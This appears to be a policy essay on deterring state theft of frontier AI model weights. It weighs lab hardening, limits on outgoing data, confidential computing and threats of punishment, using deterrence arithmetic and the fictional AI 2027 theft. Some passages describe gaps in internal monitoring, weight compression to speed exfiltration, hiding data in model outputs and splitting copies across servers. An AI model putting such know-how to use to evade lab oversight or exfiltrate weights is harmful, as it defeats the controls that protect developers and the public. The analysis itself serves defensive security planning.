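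Monitoring still has gaps, which a recruited employee would look for. Anthropic wants complete records of its important AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that in August 2026 it extended monitoring to most internal use of its most capable AI agents. But according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the company's sensitive computing clusters.

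### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights take up a large file, so a laboratory can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. The number of days a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the amount that can leave each day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which would fill 3,600 gigabytes at two bytes each.

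| Daily limit | Days to copy the weights | Chance of going unnoticed if defenders have a 1% chance of detection each day | Same, with a 0.1% chance each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 36 | 70% | 96% |
| 10 gigabytes | 360 | 3% | 70% |
| 1 gigabyte | 3,600 | Almost zero | 3% |

These figures assume the thief uses the whole allowance, and a thief who had to share it with ordinary traffic would need longer. In January 2026, however, Brown and colleagues estimated that compressing the weights could cut the transfer time from months to days, so a laboratory should set its limit with a large safety margin.

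In the deterrence condition, *sV* < *c* + *arL*, a slow transfer lowers *s*, the thief's chance of success, because defenders have more time to notice it. It can also lower *V*, the value of the stolen model, because a thief who needs 360 days gets a model almost a year old. Lohn estimated that Chinese models were only about half a year behind, so by then China might already have a better model.

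A hardware limit works even when nobody notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the machines that use the weights in "weight enclaves", separate areas of the network whose connections physically cannot carry more than a fixed amount of data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which would need physical protection.

The method suits models that a company uses internally much better than models it sells to the public. Brown and colleagues assume that each user of a text-only service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. With 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. A company could not reduce that total much without turning away customers, and images and video would increase it enormously. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this defence. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be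 ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use.

Laboratories can reduce the amount of data they need to send out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending only the final answer. Laboratories can also check that answers come from the model, which makes it harder for a thief to hide stolen data in them. Anthropic has built a prototype of such a check, although its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the model's output.

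### Making a stolen copy useless

Benefit denial means making a stolen model less useful, so it could work even if the thief got the whole file. The most promising method is to make the weights usable only on approved machines. An ordinary server may store the weights encrypted, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the server can then copy them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which receives the key only after proving that it is approved and running approved software.

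A thief who copied the encrypted file would have several terabytes of meaningless numbers. *V* would fall almost to zero unless the thief also stole the key or an approved machine, so the laboratory would have to guard those instead. A key is too small for limits on outgoing data to stop its theft, so Thiergart and colleagues would store keys in a part of the chip that even the server's own software cannot read.

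In RAND's *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible security projects by importance. The leaders ranked confidential computing fourth and a "secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and lets other machines use the model without having access to them.

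Current chips don't yet provide this level of protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor instead of the AI chip itself, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Manufacturers also don't promise that their protections will resist someone who physically opens the machine. An intruder might also leak the weights by combining several approved operations. Hardware changes take years, so laboratories that want them by 2028 have to persuade chip companies now to make them.

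A thief may also hesitate to use a model that might be sabotaged. Lohn reports that in 2026 the leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. Lohn adds that China's government is acutely aware that an AI system's developers might be able to trigger hidden behaviour in it. If a military hacking unit worried about this, it would have to test a stolen model at length or avoid using it for its most sensitive work. Either would lower *V*, even if the laboratory had planted nothing.

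Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately. A watermark leaves the model just as useful but raises *a*, the chance that investigators identify the thief. Investigators would need the stolen weights to read the watermark, so it would help little if the thief kept the model secret.

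### What hardening costs

Reaching SL5 would change researchers' daily work. Under the draft standard, the laboratory's main research network would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would work in secure rooms without phones, cameras or microphones, and no program could run near the weights until someone had tested it and approved it with a digital signature. Each weight enclave would have to fit inside a single facility. This could prevent companies from training one model across several distant data centres, unless they could do so by moving disks between sites.

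In May 2026 Anthropic said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and was running real workloads on it to see how much the security reduced productivity. It had not added matching physical security because it had prioritized other work. Despite its earlier doubts, it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

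A laboratory could reduce the burden by protecting only its most dangerous models this strictly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with models that a company uses internally, which are often more capable than its products or lack their safeguards, and setting a level close to SL4 as the minimum for the riskiest of them. Strict protection suits internal models because they have fewer users and send out less data. The article also suggests asking employees which security measures they could tolerate, because a company that makes their work miserable may lose them to a less secure competitor.

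The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. Its plan would let laboratories put off some of the disruption. They would begin the slow work now, including construction and chip design, so that from 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But those six months might be especially dangerous, because a state that noticed the preparations would have a reason to steal the model before they were complete.

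### Thieves who take another route

A thief can choose the easiest way in. If hacking the network has a 10% chance of success and recruiting an employee has an 8% chance at the same cost, cutting the chance of a successful hack to 1% lowers the thief's best chance only from 10% to 8%. RAND therefore warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

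A state can also choose a different laboratory. If three American companies have models of similar quality, it only needs to break into the one with the weakest security. Hardening the other two protects their business but does little to keep the technology from China. The United States benefits fully only when the least secure of the three improves, and that company may have the least money for security or the least interest in it.

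Defenders can still benefit from hardening that only pushes a state to another method. A state that gives up on stealing the weights and turns to distillation gets only an imitation of the model. If it steals research secrets instead, it still has to train its own model, but for a state that already has plenty of chips, a few good ideas might be worth almost as much as the weights.

### AI on both sides

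AI is making intruders more capable just as laboratories try to harden their systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed rapid progress in carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

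Benchmark results do not directly measure how well a model would do against a defended laboratory, but defenders also have much less time to react than they once did. The average gap between discovering a software flaw and confirming a working way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours, according to the same article. A laboratory that installs security updates weekly would have been well ahead of most attackers in 2022 but could now be several days too late.

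Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about 20 AI models, each with its own task, to attack real victims. The attacker used familiar tools, but the AI could try many approaches. Lohn thinks this threatens the usual strategy of stacking imperfect defences, because an AI that keeps probing can find their weaknesses. In the earlier example, the intruder had a 30% chance of getting past each layer. If AI doubled that to 60%, the chance of getting past all eight layers would rise 256-fold, to about 1.7%.

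AI also lowers *c*, the cost of an operation, so a state can fail more often before giving up. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI lets intruders work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

AI also helps defenders. Most major break-ins have exploited simple mistakes, such as default passwords or unencrypted files, and Lohn expects AI to help find and fix these. An AI laboratory also has its newest model before anyone else does, so it can search its own systems for flaws with a tool that intruders don't have. In October, Anthropic said that its automated system for testing filters against biological weapons had matched or beaten the best human attackers in all 24 comparisons, usually finishing in one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself,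 and the tests did not cover network security.

Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. Lohn reports that AI has already produced more bug reports than some software maintainers can handle. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. A laboratory can update its systems faster than a hospital or a power company can, so it has a better chance of gaining more than its attackers do. In April 2026, Lohn thought it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall.

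### Whether anyone can protect a file in daily use

Experts disagree widely about whether all this would be enough. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Pessimists can point out that encryption cannot fully protect the weights, because the chip has to decrypt them whenever the model runs. The machines also need suppliers, guards and technicians, any of whom a state could recruit. RAND assumes that states have methods that outside experts do not know about. It also notes serious breaches at organisations with very strong security, including American intelligence agencies, which already have the cleared staff and isolated networks that laboratories would be copying.

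But many of the secrets that spies have stolen from intelligence agencies were small enough to carry out on a memory stick. Frontier weights are much larger, and a laboratory can let people use them without letting anyone read the whole file. The physical limit on outgoing data also does not depend on trusting every employee or detecting every intruder. SL5 is therefore plausible for a model that stays inside a laboratory, but considerably less so for one that serves millions of customers.

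Even if the pessimists are right that nobody can guarantee a successful defence, deterrence doesn't require one. If an operation costs $1 billion and the model is worth $5 billion to the thief, a calculating state will stay away once it thinks its chance of success is below 20%. But RAND points out that states reuse their tools and spy networks, so one more operation costs them much less than starting from scratch. If the additional cost were $200 million, the chance would have to fall below 4%. A laboratory can't know that it has lowered the chance to either figure when experts disagree about whether a defence would stop almost everyone or almost no one.

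A state considering theft does not know how strong the defences are either. That may help deter it, because a state that overestimates them will hold back from a theft that might have succeeded. Anthropic removes some security details from the public version of its roadmap so that attackers can't use them, but this also leaves attackers with little evidence that the defences are strong. Regular tests by trusted outsiders could help, because the testers could publish their overall verdict without revealing how the defences work.

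The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues do not seem to expect hardening to be enough. They ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI as the most important project, above every technical measure. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI laboratories' security and, as the paper acknowledges, could profit from some of the recommendations. But Irregular would gain more from the technical measures than from a government strategy, so its interests do not explain this ranking.

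### Making security a condition of public support

If companies will not pay for this level of security themselves, the government could require it. Lohn thinks the few existing laws are too vague. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report incidents and have cyber defences, but do not specify what those defences should be. He wants a more detailed federal law for the largest developers. One of SB 53's thresholds is annual revenue of at least $500 million, and companies of that size can afford good security.

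Lohn suggests that, if Congress does not act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to issue orders to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. It could at least require them to report breaches. This would make it harder for a company to hide a theft and so help the government decide whom to punish, though it would not stop an intruder. Anthropic (2026) similarly proposed in June that the law should treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident.

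Lohn's broadest proposal is that Congress should withhold support from AI developers until they show that they can protect their technology. The companies have asked for, or could benefit from, energy and water infrastructure, financial backing for data centres, faster construction permits and relief from copyright claims. Lohn argues that without this condition, American taxpayers would be paying for models that China could take.

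This would give companies a financial reason to improve their security without fining anyone. It would also reach the right companies, since those building the largest data centres need the most help. Congress would still have to define adequate protection. If it demanded SL5 immediately, nobody would qualify. It could instead require SL4 for the most capable models and tie later support to progress towards SL5, with outside inspectors checking each stage.

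The proposal depends on the government being willing to refuse support to companies that do not commit to adequate security. A president who wants new data centres quickly, partly to stay ahead of China, may accept weak promises rather than delay construction. The companies would know this, just as a foreign government may know that Washington will not risk a trade deal to punish it for spying. Congress could make the condition harder to ignore by writing specific security requirements into the funding laws, but it would first have to resist the same pressure to build quickly.

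## How rising stakes change the calculation

A more valuable model is usually harder to protect with threats of punishment, because the penalty has to outweigh a larger expected gain. But the victim also has more to lose, so it may be more willing to punish theft. How far this offsets the thief's greater willingness to take risks depends partly on how much the stolen model is worth to the state that takes it.

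### What a state gains from stolen weights

A state short of chips would probably earn very little by selling public access to a stolen model. Banerjee expects this to be true even of an unreleased model, because the developer would respond by releasing its own best model. The thief could instead sell the weights to other governments, perhaps for $100 million or more. But Banerjee doubts the weights are worth that much, because the buyers could not profit from selling access either and might be able to download an open model that is almost as good.

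A model that speeds up AI research could be worth far more. Banerjee's example is a model that makes research five times faster. A rival that stole it could do six months of research in about five weeks if the model sped up every part. If half of those six months went on experiments that the model could not speed up, the research would take about 16 weeks, which still saves ten. Most stolen models gradually become outdated, but this one could help the thief build its replacement.

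China may want the best American model less than Americans assume. Lohn told the congressional commission that American companies want the most capable system at almost any cost, while Chinese companies want to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. China also blocks American AI services and may fear relying on foreign technology that it could lose access to in a crisis, though stolen weights would avoid that risk.

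Even so, the leading models are becoming more useful for hacking, which gives China more reason to steal them. Lohn adds that theft could help Chinese industry while weakening American companies' markets and influence abroad. *V*, the value of the stolen model to the thief, is therefore probably rising, but Beijing may see it rising more slowly than Washington does.

### What holds the gain down

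A thief needs chips to use a stolen model. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of computing power might prevent it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. The shortage matters especially for AI research, which needs chips both to run the model and to test its ideas.

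The thief may also lack the know-how behind the model, which the weights mostly don't reveal. But Banerjee mentions that if the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief might learn some of the company's methods by asking the model about them.

Lohn describes the same limit in chipmaking. Even with stolen designs, it is hard to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, and keeping one running takes decades of engineers' experience. But companies are now writing down more of this kind of knowledge for AI agents to use, and hackers can copy those files. A thief who stole a laboratory's model weights and its agents' working notes might also get much of the know-how.

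Lacking know-how slows a thief down but does not make theft pointless. China used the stolen F-35 designs in a similar fighter of its own, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk about laboratory security. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone.

### The condition with numbers

The deterrence condition, *sV* < *c* + *arL*, shows how these changes in value affect threats and defences. The figures below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. An attempt costs the thief 2, the victim has a 60% chance of identifying the thief, and the penalty would cost the thief 100.

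| Situation | Value of the model (*V*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Chance of a penalty after identification (*r*) | Thief's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences, weak threat | 100 | 50% | 20% | +36 |
| Weak defences, strong threat | 100 | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| Strong defences, weak threat | 100 | 10% | 20% | −4 |
| The same, with a more valuable model | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | +86 |

At the lower value, either measure can discourage the theft. Quadrupling the chance of a penalty reduces the thief's expected gain to zero, and cutting the chance of success to 10% turns it into an expected loss.

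When the model becomes ten times as valuable, the same defences and threat no longer deter theft. To restore deterrence, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 817, or the laboratory would have to cut the thief's chance of success from 10% to below 1.4%. Cutting it that far would probably require something close to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

Hardening becomes more important as the stakes rise. With these figures, each percentage point off the chance of success lowers the thief's expected payoff by 1 when the model is worth 100, and by 10 when it is worth 1,000. Each percentage point added to the chance of a penalty lowers the payoff by 0.6 in both cases, because the effect depends only on the size of the penalty. However, each further point off the chance of success is likely to be harder to achieve than the last.

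Limiting the thief's supply of chips could also help deter theft. Suppose the model would be worth 1,000 to a state with plenty of chips but only 200 to one without. With the strong defences and weak threat, the thief's expected gain falls from 86 to 6, and a penalty of 150 is enough to deter the theft.

### Whether resolve keeps up

In the calculations so far, the victim responds to every theft in the same way, whatever the model is worth. A government would probably be more willing to punish the theft of a strategically important model than the theft of an ordinary product. The next table keeps the strong defences and shows the thief's expected gain under different assumptions about the victim's response.

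| How the threat changes with the model's value | *V* = 100 | *V* = 500 | *V* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither *r* nor *L* changes | −4 | +36 | +86 |
| *r* rises in proportion to *V*, up to 100%, and *L* stays at 100 | −4 | −12 | +38 |
| *r* stays at 20%, and *L* rises in proportion to *V* | −4 | −12 | −22 |

Growing resolve strengthens the threat up to a point. In the second row, the threat deters theft of any model worth less than 620, compared with 140 if resolve does not change. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so a victim that is already certain to punish can strengthen the threat only by making the penalty heavier.

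The third row looks better because the penalty has no such limit, but this assumes that the victim is as willing to impose a penalty of 1,000 as one of 100. If that willingness fell in proportion, from 20% to 2%, the expected penalty would not change and the thief would again expect to gain 86.

For very valuable models, the cost of the operation hardly matters. The thief is deterred only if its chance of success is lower than the chance of identification (*a*) times the chance of punishment (*r*) times the ratio of the penalty to the model's value. With a 60% chance of identification and a 20% chance of punishment, a penalty equal to the model's value deters a thief whose chance of success is below about 12%.

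Rising stakes should strengthen a government's resolve somewhat. A government that expects larger losses from future thefts has more to gain by building a reputation for punishing them. It may also accept weaker evidence. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, if higher stakes raised the victim's benefit of punishing the guilty party from 0.25 to 0.5, the victim would need to be only 50% sure of guilt instead of 75%. But it would then punish more innocent states, which would give them less reason to refrain from theft.

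As the stakes rise, the thief's resolve may grow as fast as the victim's. Libicki points out that an aggressor threatened with retaliation has every reason to make its counter-threat as painful and credible as possible. The more it wants the model, the more it will be willing to risk to keep it.

At the extreme, a state might steal because it fears what will happen if it stays behind. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. He defines that loss as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. For a government with that fear, *V* includes its own survival, and trade sanctions would look minor. Libicki notes that the leaders of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 could be optimistic about a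 confrontation while pessimistic about their prospects if they did nothing.

American resolve might also weaken when the penalty could start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to building superintelligence. Assessing their theory, Delaney thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war if China started sabotaging American AI projects. This is one researcher's estimate about sabotage, but one of his reasons also applies to theft. He argues that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating other countries, and that they could accept an outcome in which both powers remained strong. That outcome might be even easier to accept after a theft, because the United States would still have its own copy of the model.

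Libicki suggests that cyberattacks could impose a heavier penalty without provoking as much retaliation if they target a country's leaders while barely affecting its population. The leaders might struggle to justify retaliation to a public that had noticed nothing. He also warns that such attacks can hit the wrong people. For example, emptying a dictator's foreign bank account may hurt the bank more than the dictator.

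### A theft in fiction

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, includes a detailed story about weight theft that shows how these pressures might combine. Because the story is invented, it is not evidence of what a real government would do.

In the story, China is about six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain, and has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal. Banerjee considers the same choice but suspects real thieves would get many chances, because security is hard.

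A thief with one chance may be willing to wait even if the defences are improving. Suppose today's model is worth 100 and the thief has a 50% chance of stealing it, so an attempt is worth 50 before costs and penalties. Next year's model will be worth 1,000. Waiting is the better choice if the thief expects to have more than a 5% chance of stealing that model. Today's model may therefore be safe for a while, but only because the thief is saving its best method for a more important model.

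China waits until February 2027 to steal a model, then takes Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an employee's credentials to copy about 4% of the file from each of roughly 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's AI systems detects the unusual traffic, and officials can tell at once that a state is responsible. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it has spent too little on infiltrating the company.

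The president then authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. But China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single protected site with no outside network connections, so the attacks do little immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent starts using the stolen model.

In the story, the victim identifies the thief and decides to punish it, but the penalty, *L*, turns out to be small. Hardening can therefore also protect the thief, because a state that expects retaliation in kind can lower *L* by securing its own data centres before it steals. The fictional president could still have used sanctions, which don't depend on breaking into anything. Nothing in the story suggests that Washington had told Beijing beforehand what it would do, so it illustrates failed retaliation better than a failed threat.

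### When a harder target makes a threat stronger

Better defences at a laboratory make theft harder and can also make punishment more likely. A thief who can get in with a deceptive email needs only a small team, and the victim may not know whether a state, a contractor or a criminal gang sent it. Getting into a well-protected laboratory may take recruited employees, tampered equipment and hundreds of specialists working for years. Few states could do that, so there are fewer suspects, and the operation involves more people and equipment that might expose it. The thief's government would also find it harder to claim that a contractor had acted alone.

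Suppose hardening cuts the thief's chance of success to 10% and also raises the cost of an attempt from 2 to 5, the chance of identification from 60% to 80%, and the chance that an identified thief is punished from 20% to 30%. Together, the threat and the defences then deter theft of any model worth less than 290. If hardening had changed only the chance of success, the limit would have been 140.

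This effect isn't guaranteed. The groups that can beat strong defences are often the best at hiding who they are. A better-defended network may also lead the thief to work through an employee with legitimate access, who leaves fewer suspicious traces.

AI could weaken the effect further. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which a defender and an attacker each decide how much to spend on AI. The attacker's AI works partly by wearing down existing defences, so stronger defences increase what the attacker gains from spending more. The benefit shrinks with each additional unit of spending. If attackers respond to hardened laboratories by buying more AI instead of recruiting more people, a large operation may no longer need many people, and investigators would have fewer of them to catch talking about it.

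### When they compete for money and attention

Threats and defences don't compete much for money at first, because announcing a threat is cheap, while secure buildings and special hardware are expensive. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States could develop a strategy for deterring AI theft without any new technical capabilities. The cost of a threat comes later, if the government has to carry it out.

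Threatening punishment and hardening laboratories compete for senior officials' time. A national deterrence strategy would need agreement among the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense, and Gekker and colleagues say no office currently has the job of extending existing deterrence policy to AI. The leaders they consulted ranked such a strategy first for importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective projects. Sharing information about threats and incidents made the top ten for both. It would help laboratories stop intruders and help the government identify them, so officials short of time could reasonably start there.

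Companies may also decide that full deterrence is not worth the money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender that first chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, after which an attacker decides whether an attack is worthwhile. Deterring the attacker is the defender's best choice only if finding or repairing flaws is cheap enough. In one example, the defender invests in both, but attacking is still worthwhile and the attacker gets in a third of the time. The investment still makes sense because the system is expected to spend about 60% less time compromised than it would without it. A credible penalty could make up some of the difference between the security a company will buy and the security needed to deter an attack.

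A public threat can backfire by drawing attention to the target. Gekker and colleagues warn that calling AI systems strategic assets may tell adversaries that the systems are both valuable and vulnerable. Suppose such an announcement raised a thief's estimate of a model's value from 100 to 150. If the thief had a 10% chance of success, the expected gain would rise by 5, and the announcement would still help if it raised the chance of a penalty from 20% to more than 28%. At a 50% chance of success, the expected gain would rise by 25, and the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 62%. A government would therefore do better to improve the laboratories' defences before drawing attention to them.

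Gekker and colleagues propose limiting this problem by writing two versions of the strategy. A detailed, largely classified version would guide officials, while a short public one would leave out the exact responses. This would keep the government's options open, but the public version would still have to make clear which thefts mattered.

A promise to punish thieves could also encourage companies to spend less on security. The government could try to prevent this by promising to punish only thefts from laboratories that meet a minimum security standard. But thieves would then know which laboratories they could rob without punishment, and the government would still have a national interest in responding if one of those laboratories lost an important model.

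### From theft to sabotage

Hardening might make a rival more dangerous if the stakes rose high enough. Delaney points out that a country still able to steal the leader's weights may expect to keep up, and so have no need to attack the leader's data centres. If theft became impossible, it might turn to sabotage.

Suppose the rival expects to gain 86 from stealing the model worth 1,000 and 40 from sabotaging the developer's data centres, so it prefers theft. If the laboratory then cuts the chance of a successful theft from 10% to 1%, the expected gain from theft drops to −4 and the rival's best option becomes sabotage, which makes the conflict worse even though the defences have deterred the theft.

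Some people might therefore prefer weaker security. Delaney lists stopping short of SL5 as one policy for someone who wants the threat of sabotage to slow down both countries. Rivals could then see more of each other's work and disrupt it with cyberattacks, which would make missile strikes less likely. He does not endorse every argument he lists, and he also includes the opposite advice for people who would rather the United States win the race, which is to harden data centres in advance.

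The argument for weaker security has little force for today's models. Sabotage would give China none of an American model's abilities and would be much more provocative than copying a file. Weaker defences would also help every other thief, including criminals and North Korea. Even if models become much more powerful, being able to steal the weights might not make China feel safe. If it had too few chips to keep up with America even when using the same model, it would still have a reason to sabotage American data centres.
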